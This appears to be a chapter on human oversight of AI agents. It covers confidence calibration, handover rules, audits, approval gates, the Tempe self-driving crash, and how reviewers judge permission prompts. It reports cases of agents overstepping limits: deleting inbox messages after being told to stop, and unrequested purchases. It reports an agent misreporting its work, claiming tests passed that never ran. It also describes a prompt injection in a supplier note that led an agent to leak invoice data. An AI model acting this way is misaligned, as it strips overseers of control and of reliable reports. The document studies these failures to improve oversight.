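Models have improved greatly in the three or more years since these experiments, but their estimates of their own reliability have not kept up. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its average chance of success at 62 percent and succeeded on about 10 percent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted 77 percent success and achieved 22 percent. Calibration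 was best when they told the agent to treat the assessment as a search for bugs.

This kind of overconfidence can be partly corrected if the model is more confident in the cases where it is more likely to succeed. Khaitan and colleagues' model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so an operator with enough past results could learn how often it succeeds when it states 62 percent. Rescaling won't help if confidence is unrelated to correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess authors' ages and found that for five of them confidence was either unrelated or negatively related to correctness. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, sending the low-confidence answers to a person would have selected the wrong cases for review. The task is narrow and unusual, so the result is a reason to be wary of untested confidence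 scores, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two scored better on calibration than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Calibration training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it raised the accuracy of answers given with at least 70 percent confidence from 24 percent to 78 percent. After training, though, answers given with 50 to 70 percent confidence were right only 38 percent of the time.

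A system also has to use its estimate sensibly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about things like loans and hotel bookings, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. They then worked out the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, so two models from the same family would send very different numbers of cases to the same reviewers. Without the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

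*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which asking an expert always scored worse than answering alone. A correct answer gained a model one point, but consulting the expert lost it at least 1.5, so even a model that was sure to be wrong did better on its own. All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still asked for help, in 21 to 94 percent of trials. The expert's accuracy, *h* in the handover rule, also had little effect on how often the models asked. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent, a system choosing by expected score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6.

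In a further experiment with eight models, You and colleagues had a separate program make the choice for the model by comparing the expected scores. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. A program that used only each model's average accuracy, and ignored its confidence on the particular question, did just as well, so the gain seems to have come from doing the arithmetic properly. An insurer should probably use ordinary software, not the model, to calculate when to hand a case to a person.

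Another option is to train the model to do the calculation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected cost before each decision. It then chose correctly in nearly every test, including tests on a kind of decision it had not been trained on. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84 percent.

### Where the trigger fails

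A *confident error* never reaches a reviewer, because the system's estimate of *p* is too low to trigger a handover. If the system gives a forged invoice a 0.1 percent chance of being a problem, the payment goes through without review. Such errors are common in current systems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that research agents from six laboratories had given 72 percent of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The share was about 50 percent under a provisional rescoring that no longer counted some of those answers as wrong. Lowering the threshold for handover catches some of these errors, but the insurer then also pays to review many correct decisions made with the same confidence.

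Asking the model to check its own work has limited value here. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user had supplied it, largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

Conditions can also change after calibration. An insurer may have measured *p* on last year's claims, and then a new kind of heat pump starts to leak in a way nobody has seen before. The estimate may stay at 2 percent while the real error rate climbs to 20 percent. The conformal prediction guarantee also lapses, because the new claims come from a different distribution. Changing the model has much the same effect. Under Chang's rule, permissions don't carry over to an updated model, which can't take high-stakes actions until it has met the accuracy requirement itself.

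Hard cases raise a different problem, because the reviewer often gets them wrong too. Suppose a staged accident comes with excellent forged paperwork. The system has a 21 percent chance of getting the claim wrong, and the reviewer, who reads the same paperwork, has a 20 percent chance. The review is worth 50 euros. If the insurer instead uses the reviewer's average error rate of 1 percent, the rule values the review at 1,000 euros, and the insurer will rely on her to catch fraud that she will mostly miss. Fatigue and disagreement over what counts as risky raise her error rate further.

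### Following the rules and doing what the user meant

Before the software agent deletes 4,000 log files, a program can check definitively whether the files are in a permitted directory, whether the number is under a set limit and whether the agent may use the delete command. The agent could pass every check and still delete the wrong logs, because the question of whether they are the right ones has no definite answer. Bhatia and Neuman call following the rules "rule conformance" and doing what was intended "intent fidelity".

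Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can ever verify intent fidelity, even afterwards, because intent has no formal definition and is hidden in the user's mind. Developers collect feedback instead, which shows what users will tolerate. This leads to what they call a calibration paradox. To set a threshold for asking, the developer has to compare the system's estimates with what users wanted, but has no record of that.

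This argument is too strong for simple cases. A user who says "not those, I needed them" has made the agent's mistake clear. The argument is stronger when the user says nothing. If an agent deletes the wrong logs and the user doesn't notice for six months, the developer's data will show a satisfied user during that time.

Bhatia and Neuman advise reporting the two results separately, with a plain pass or fail for the rules and an openly uncertain score for intent. Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by agents. Its cryptography can tie a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window. The standard also carries the user's open-ended instructions but does not enforce them, although its name may lead people to think it does.

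They would also set the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is. This fits the handover rule, since a reversible mistake has a small *L*. An agent that moves the logs to a folder where they stay for 30 days can act on a fairly weak guess about what "old" meant. It should ask before deleting them permanently, because *L* is then large.

Agents differ greatly in how often they ask the user for missing details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important details missing and a tool for questioning the user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three now have successors, but the differences between them are a good reason to measure how often a new model asks before relying on it to do so.

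### Random audits

Reviewers can find confident errors by checking claims at random, regardless of the system's confidence. Suppose 20 of each day's 10,000 claims are confident errors. An audit of 1 percent would check 100 claims a day and find one of these errors about every five days. The other 99 percent of the errors would still go out, so the audit is nearly useless for catching individual mistakes.

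It also fails the handover rule. With an average error rate of 0.2 percent, a perfect reviewer saves 10 euros per claim but costs 20, so the insurer would spend 2,000 euros a day to avoid an expected loss of 1,000. For claims worth 100,000 euros, the same reviewer would save 200 euros per claim at the same error rate, and the insurer should have someone review every claim.

By auditing ordinary claims, the insurer can learn how often its system is confidently wrong, which it can't learn from the system's own output. After 100 working days, the reviewers will have checked 10,000 claims and found about 20 errors, enough to estimate that the system makes between 12 and 31 confident errors a day. A short run of audits without errors is weak evidence that the system is accurate. If it makes 20 confident errors a day, there is a 37 percent chance that a five-day week of audits finds none.

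Audits are much better at detecting a sudden change. If the leaking heat pumps raise the number of confident errors to 500 a day, the audit will include about five of them on the first day, and someone then has to notice that they all involve heat pumps.

An audit can also provide the data that learning to defer requires, since it covers claims the system would have decided alone. For this purpose, the reviewer should decide each claim before she sees the system's answer, and the insurer should compare both answers with any later evidence, such as a successful appeal. Without that comparison, every disagreement counts as the system's error, and *h* is zero by construction. An auditor fooled by the same forged invoice as the system will record the claim as correct, so the audit measures only the errors that a person can recognise.

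### Predicting what the reviewer would say

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed another use for occasional reviews, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, there is a very small random chance, perhaps 0.001 percent, that it consults her. If it does, she gets the relevant context and can take as long as she likes. Otherwise, the system predicts what she would have said and acts on the prediction. The system must not be able to tell in advance which cases she will see. At the insurer, a chance of 0.001 percent would mean one real consultation every ten days.

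In Christiano's scheme, the reviewer's predicted judgement affects all 10,000 claims, whereas an ordinary audit affects only the small sample it checks. The cost of each review falls almost to zero, but the system adds prediction errors to the reviewer's own. If she would be wrong on 1 percent of claims and the system mispredicts her on another 1 percent, the combined error is at most 2 percent. Compared with a system that is wrong 4 percent of the time, that saves at least 100 euros on a 5,000-euro claim. If she would be wrong 3.8 percent of the time, the prediction errors could easily cancel the gain.

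The scheme could prevent mistakes where the system follows its instructions and produces something any sensible person would have objected to. It could also improve on a real reviewer who has 96 seconds per file, because the system can try to predict what she would conclude after a day's thought. But the system can be confident in a wrong prediction. A system trained on a few dozen consultations a year would need a good general understanding of people to predict her conclusions well, and Christiano accepts that weaker systems would have to consult the person much more often. He also wants some real consultations to continue so that she stays in practice.

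Predicting a reviewer's decision doesn't collect the evidence she might collect, for example by ringing the plumber. For the burst pipe, the most useful prediction may be that she would want to see the invoice before deciding, in which case the system should hold the claim and get the invoice. A prediction also can't supply a licensed handler's authority or give a claimant a hearing. If the insurer promised either, it must hand the claim to a person, even when the system could predict that person's decision perfectly.

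## How late the person can step in

Handing a case to a reviewer helps only while the reviewer can still change the outcome. How early the reviewer must see it depends on what the action does and how hard it is to undo.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

An agent that moves the old logs to a folder that keeps them for 30 days can act first and tell the user afterwards. If it is going to delete them permanently, it has to get the user's approval first, because even one second after the deletion is too late for the user to stop it.

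The amount of harm also matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm done by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible and affects only the user's own workspace, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

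The size of an error doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse, so a single scale, though convenient, can't always capture both. An insurer may never recover a wrong payment of 200 euros, but the loss is small enough to leave to audits. A faulty update that takes the claims website down for a morning is fully reversible, but it could affect thousands of people, so someone should approve the update first.

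Who bears the harm also matters. Zhu and Cai point out that the people an agent affects may not have given it the task or operated it, and that they need their own ways to hear about a decision, contest it and get a remedy. A user who approves the deletion of her own files takes the risk herself, but if she approves an email to 500 customers, most of the risk falls on people who never saw the prompt.

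| Action | When it becomes final | Who bears a mistake | Where the person belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves logs to a 30-day folder | After 30 days | The user | Afterwards, with a notice and an undo button |
| Agent deletes logs permanently | Within about a second | The user and anyone else who needs the records | Before the command runs |
| Agent emails 500 customers | When the messages leave | The customers and the company | Before sending |
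| Insurer pays a 200-euro claim | When the transfer goes through | The insurer | Afterwards, in audits |
| Insurer refuses a claim for a leaking roof | When the damage spreads or the claimant gives up | The claimant | Before the letter goes out, with a fast appeal |

Some designers let an agent do more on its own as its record improves. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends doing this for one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for irreversible actions. The rule comes from a practitioner's article that suggests widening authority once people approve about 95 percent of proposals unchanged. The article gives no measurements to support that threshold, which may also be too easy to reach, since Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and may not read them all.

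### Testing whether a gate holds

An instruction to ask first cannot by itself block an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The instruction was only text that the model had read, and no separate software blocked the deletions.

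Even a real gate may not hold in every situation. Jarmak recommends following a proposed action all the way to its effect and making each part of the gate fail in turn. For the agent's delete command, that would mean at least these tests:

- **Refusal:** The tester clicks deny and checks that the files are still on the disk. The agent then tries to delete them another way, for example by running a script.
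- **Changed action:** The tester approves the deletion of one directory, then changes the command to name another. The gate should ask again.
- **Old approval:** The tester approves the deletion but runs it a day later, when the directory contains new files. The old approval should no longer work.
- **Broken component:** The tester switches off the program that shows the prompt, then the one that checks the command. The files should stay where they are each time.
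- **No answer:** The tester ignores the prompt until its deadline passes and sees what the agent does.

The tester should use a copy of the server, because a gate that fails on the live one would destroy real files.

A gate *fails open* if it lets actions through when one of its components breaks. Jarmak found this fault in two of the author's own systems. One was an approval queue that scripts could bypass when components were missing. The other was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but stopped blocking them when a required program was missing. These cases don't show how common the fault is, and Jarmak describes the evidence on human gates in general as only directional.

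Yan built a permission system that does the opposite. It sits between an agent and its tools, and uses a language model to label each tool by what it can do, such as spend money or delete things. The user's rules apply to those labels. If no rule applies, or the labelling fails, the system asks the user.

The system can let through an action it should block even when every component is running. In a test of rules that should have blocked whole categories of tools, wrong labels let 14 percent of those tools through. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced this to 11 percent but raised the share of other tools that the system needlessly stopped or asked about from 4 to 7 percent. The remaining errors were labels to which the model gave high confidence, so testing only for broken components would have missed them.

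### When nobody answers

Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the reviewer is asleep, busy or on holiday. An agent about to delete something permanently should wait. Waiting does more harm at the insurer, because a claimant still has a wet floor while the payment is stuck in a queue. The insurer could give each case a deadline, after which it passes to a second reviewer, and then to a manager who must answer that day.

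Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and she can undo it later. This puts her on the loop instead of in it, which is reasonable for moving files to a 30-day folder. It would not be reasonable for a permanent deletion, because if she stepped away during a ten-second countdown, her absence would count as consent.

An immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems. Depending on the task, it may be safer for the robot to put down its load, back away slowly or keep holding on with less force. The survey recommends specifying in advance which response each kind of warning requires, how soon, and who is responsible for resolving it.

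### The time condition

A person who watches a system has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. Let *n*, *u* and *a* be the time each of these takes, with *a* including any delay before the action has an effect. Let *T* be the time from the first visible sign of trouble until it is too late. The person can prevent the harm only if

*n + u + a < T*

Suppose a fault at the insurer starts doubling payments at 9:00. The supervisor's screen updates every 15 minutes, she needs ten minutes to rule out a storm as the cause of the increase, and the bank needs five to halt the transfers. In the worst case, the halt takes effect at 9:30. If transfers stay pending for 20 minutes, every payment ordered before 9:10 has already gone out. If the insurer holds transfers for an hour, she can stop them all.

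An approval gate makes *T* as long as the reviewer needs, provided that waiting itself does no harm. Someone who can only interrupt has only the time that the system and its surroundings allow.

Average response times can be misleading. A supervisor who usually halts payments in 15 minutes will be too late on a day when she takes 40. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends measuring how long people take to assume control under realistic workloads and communication conditions. A drill would underestimate this time if the supervisor were rested and knew it was coming.

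### The crash in Tempe

Chiodo and colleagues discuss the crash in which a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline below adds details from Smart Cities Dive and from *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

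| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The driving system detected the pedestrian, but it never correctly identified her as one or predicted her path. |
| 1.5 | It planned to swerve around her as if she were not moving. |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent. |
| About 1 | The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The system alerted her. |
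| 0.02 | She began to steer left. |

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres a second, so it was a little over 100 metres away when it detected the pedestrian. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 29 metres. On this rough calculation, an operator who saw the pedestrian when the sensors did had nearly four seconds to realise that she was crossing and start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

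An operator who relied on the car's alert had 0.2 seconds, too little time for anyone to react, and the car travelled about 3.5 metres in that time. The operator could therefore step in soon enough only by watching the road continuously. Uber's safety plan depended on this, although people predictably stop watching. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

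Little else could have prevented the crash. By design, the driving system did not use emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision, and left that to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

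Automatic braking could have helped even at the last moment. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact and was about 21 metres away. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 10. If the brakes had taken half a second to work, the car would have hit at about 27. A person who needed more than a second to react would have made almost no difference.

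The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber began leaving Volvo's warning and braking systems on while its own system was driving.

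Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted only the operator, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### When automatic protection must act

If a person can't act in time, an automatic system has to act first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast physical hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection on the machine itself, which must keep working when a remote service fails. The survey leaves decisions that allow more time to people, such as resolving an ambiguous instruction, authorising a risky task or choosing how to recover after a fault.

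Chemical plants already divide the work this way. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with 11 automatic safety functions and put AI agents above them in a supervisor's role. The agents could take steps such as starting a spare pump, but they couldn't bypass the safety functions. Without the agents, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios, at an assumed cost of 399,000 dollars. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose proposals went through a further check reduced the number of stops to between five and eight.

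Automatic protection is therefore expensive if nobody has a chance to fix the problem first. But in four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling in the condenser, no single action available to the agents could have saved production, so the plant's safety couldn't depend on a supervisor finding one. The experiment used AI agents and a simulated plant, so it doesn't measure how well human operators would have done.

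The insurer can use the same arrangement. Software could pause all transfers whenever the hourly total reaches twice its usual level, and keep them paused until the supervisor has investigated. She would no longer have to notice the fault within minutes, and she could take an hour to decide whether payments should resume if the claimants can wait that long.

### Approving a plan or a step

A reviewer can also step in before the system starts. Claude Code can show the user a plan for a whole task, and it can ask permission for individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests.

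One likely reason is that a plan gives the user more to disagree with. For the log files, the plan might be to find every log older than 90 days, delete them all and restart the server. The user can change 90 days to a year before the agent does anything. By the time a prompt shows the delete command, the 90-day cutoff is hard to spot in a list of 4,000 file names, and the user can object only by refusing the whole command.

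The two percentages don't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, while most permission requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval. The numbers of requests differ too. At these rates, a session with one plan and 50 permission prompts would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands.

A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. The user may approve the deletion of old logs before anyone knows that one directory also holds customer invoices. The agent should therefore ask her again just before the deletion, and whenever it departs from the plan. Step-by-step approval can also fail, because several steps that look harmless separately can add up to harm. For a task with irreversible steps, it makes sense for the user to approve the plan and then each of those steps, and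 for the agent to do the rest of the plan without asking.

### From approving to interrupting

Users tend to stop approving every step as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work it does before stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

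These users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each command, to being on the loop, where they watch and interrupt when needed. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean they supervise more closely, because someone who approves each command can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's reprint notes that manual approval was the default setting at the time, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to suit them.

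Whether interruption is an adequate substitute depends on how much time the person has to step in. The longest turns last over 45 minutes. If a user sees five minutes into such a turn that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, she can prevent most of the wasted work and can usually restore the old code. But a deletion that takes one second is finished before she can interrupt it.

In August 2026 Anthropic began changing Claude Code's default for new sessions on several of its plans, replacing the prompts with an automated check that tries to block irreversible or destructive commands. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

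### Rules that say "ask"

The earliest a user can decide is before the agent has any task, by setting standing rules. Yan tested whether this protects people better than approving each action. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. The overreach included reading private messages and buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass.

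One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. "Ask" meant the assistant would request permission each time.

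The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

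The rules protected people so little because most rules left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach the group faced, "never" blocked 31, "allow" let 15 through, and "ask" sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

That is an approval rate of 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for the same kinds of action in the group that was prompted for every action. If the group with rules had also approved 40 percent of its prompts, about 95 of the 245 actions (39 percent) would have gone ahead, almost exactly the other group's result. The extra overreach therefore came from people's decisions at the prompts, not from the "allow" rules.

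Yan's experiment doesn't show why the participants who set rules approved more. Part of the difference may be that participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and they may have been the most cautious. But that can't explain why more overreach went through overall. Participants may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. They reported about as much control over the assistant as the other groups did.

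Participants' earlier preferences also had limited influence. Before the simulated day began, they said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an overreach action but later set a rule that sent it to a prompt. They approved 24 of those 56. Every action involving private information in the experiment was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". That was understandable, because they couldn't know in advance that the assistant would never need it.

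Overreach in this experiment wasn't always harmful or unwelcome. For example, it included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88 percent of the participants asked to approve each action allowed it. No real money or messages were at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them, at 25 percentage points.

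The categories may have been too broad for people to choose "always" or "never". "Never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user had requested, and "always allow spending" would have let it buy the lounge pass. Yan suggests that the software could learn narrower rules from repeated answers, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. It could also show users, before they choose "ask", which actions it would ask them about and how often.

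## What the reviewer needs to see

A permission prompt lets the user refuse an action, but she can judge only what it shows her. If it leaves out the fact that should change her mind, and nothing leads her to look for it, she will make the same choice however careful she is.

### Commands and their effects

An approval prompt that shows only a command may not reveal what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", which turns source code into a working program. If an attacker has planted malicious code in an outside package that the project uses, the same command can also read the user's private login key and change her settings, but the prompt will look the same.

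Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated harm. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts didn't tell the user what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

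People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts don't show how often prompts fail. The two problems are also connected. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to approve everything automatically. If so, bad prompts may also have contributed to some of the other 80 reports.

Some of the permission prompts were hard to read. When a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in one file, Codex asked permission to run a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. Short commands can be just as uninformative, because a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever that script contains.

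Zhong and colleagues' remedy, a file system called YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can run its commands without asking, and the user then reviews which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed before committing the changes. A later review can't help once an agent has read a password, so before the agent opens a sensitive file, YoloFS names the file and asks the user for permission.

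Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in a separate layer, where a user could still reject them. The experiment didn't test whether real users would have spotted them.

A list of effects can also be too long to use. For the 4,000 log files, the user needs a summary that would reveal a mistake, such as the date of the newest file and a count of any files that aren't logs. If the directory also holds customer invoices, "3,988 logs and 12 other files" gives her a reason to look.

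### A breach made of permitted steps

An accurate account of an action's immediate effect may still omit what makes the action wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only".

1. The agent opens the invoices and the notes that came with them.
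2. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An agent asks to send an auditor a file containing data that the user said must not leave. The request looks acceptable because the agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* failure, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. Trying to send the file to a forbidden recipient would be a *local* failure, visible in the request itself.

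If the agent had ignored the note and saved only the totals in report.csv, it would have asked for permission in the same words. A reviewer who sees only that request can't tell the good file from the bad one, however carefully she reads.

She could open the attachment, and in this example the raw rows would reveal the breach. But a file's contents don't always show where they came from. A slide with one sales figure looks the same whether the agent took the figure from a press release or a confidential spreadsheet.

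An insurer can have the same problem. Suppose its system pays any claim under 200 euros without review, so someone submits 12 claims of 190 euros for damage to one kitchen. Each claim looks reasonable, so a reviewer who happened to audit the twelfth would have no reason to refuse it unless her screen also showed the other 11.

To make the history visible, Hossain and colleagues' software keeps a record of each file's sources. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading files *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits all their sources:

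*L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

*L* is the set of sources recorded for a file. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. The rule isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals comes from the same raw rows. The software must also determine whether the agent added up the rows or copied them. If the record is too incomplete to tell, the software reports the result as unknown.

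### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 proposed actions, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The actions involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing.

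| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the precise details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | All of that, the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
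| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the consequence view showed the user's restriction at the top of the screen. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the underlying events, but they had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the rules.

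Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were organised by consequence. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the second reduction was 7.9 points. Its 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so reorganising the facts may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The study was exploratory, because Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

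The consequence view didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved seven of 30 such unsafe actions with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files.

Real reviewers would also see far fewer malicious requests than these volunteers did, since half the proposals in the experiment were malicious. Suppose that only 10 requests in 1,000 are malicious and that people approve at the same rates as in the experiment. Reviewers using the consequence view would then refuse about three more malicious requests than those using the conventional prompt, but also about 58 more legitimate ones. That could be a good trade if a refusal delays work by a minute and a breach exposes a supplier's accounts. The approval rates would probably change too, because people who almost never see an attack get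 used to clicking approve.

In the handover rule, better evidence lowers *h*, the reviewer's chance of being wrong, but it can raise *c*, the cost of the review. Judging the full log took more than twice as long as judging the conventional prompt. For a reversible action with a small loss, the shorter conventional prompt may be good enough.

The consequence statements the volunteers saw were correct. In a separate test, the software behind the interface had to find the violations itself. It flagged 107 of 120, missed seven and reported incomplete evidence for six. Without the links between files and their sources, it caught 60 percent of the cumulative violations instead of 86 percent. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident statement could mislead reviewers, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one.

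### Evidence the system did not write

Hossain and colleagues' software records the commands an agent runs and never uses the agent's own description of them. An agent that has made a mistake may also describe its work wrongly. In one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The agent may not have known the file was gone, but its message would still have misled the user.

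*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. Much of this is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions, too many to describe one by one. But reports were almost as incomplete when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed or removed some of it, so a reader can't treat an incomplete report as a sign of trouble.

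Agents sometimes reported results that the log didn't support. One reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check them agreed poorly with a human reader and judged the agents too leniently.

The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. A user who approved the plan beforehand may therefore read a report that matches it, even though the agent did something else.

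A detailed log isn't independent evidence if the agent wrote it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the person believed it, although the browser showed only two.

At the insurer, the reviewer should see the plumber's invoice as well as the system's summary of it. If the system misread 3 May as 8 May, the summary will repeat the error, and she can catch it only by checking the original. The claimant may also have forged the invoice. To check that, she has to ring the plumber, using a number she didn't get from the invoice.

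Independent evidence must also be relevant to the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an agent, together with automatic checks that were accurate but covered only basic functions. The programmers knew this. Some of the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement that they didn't test, and the programmers failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

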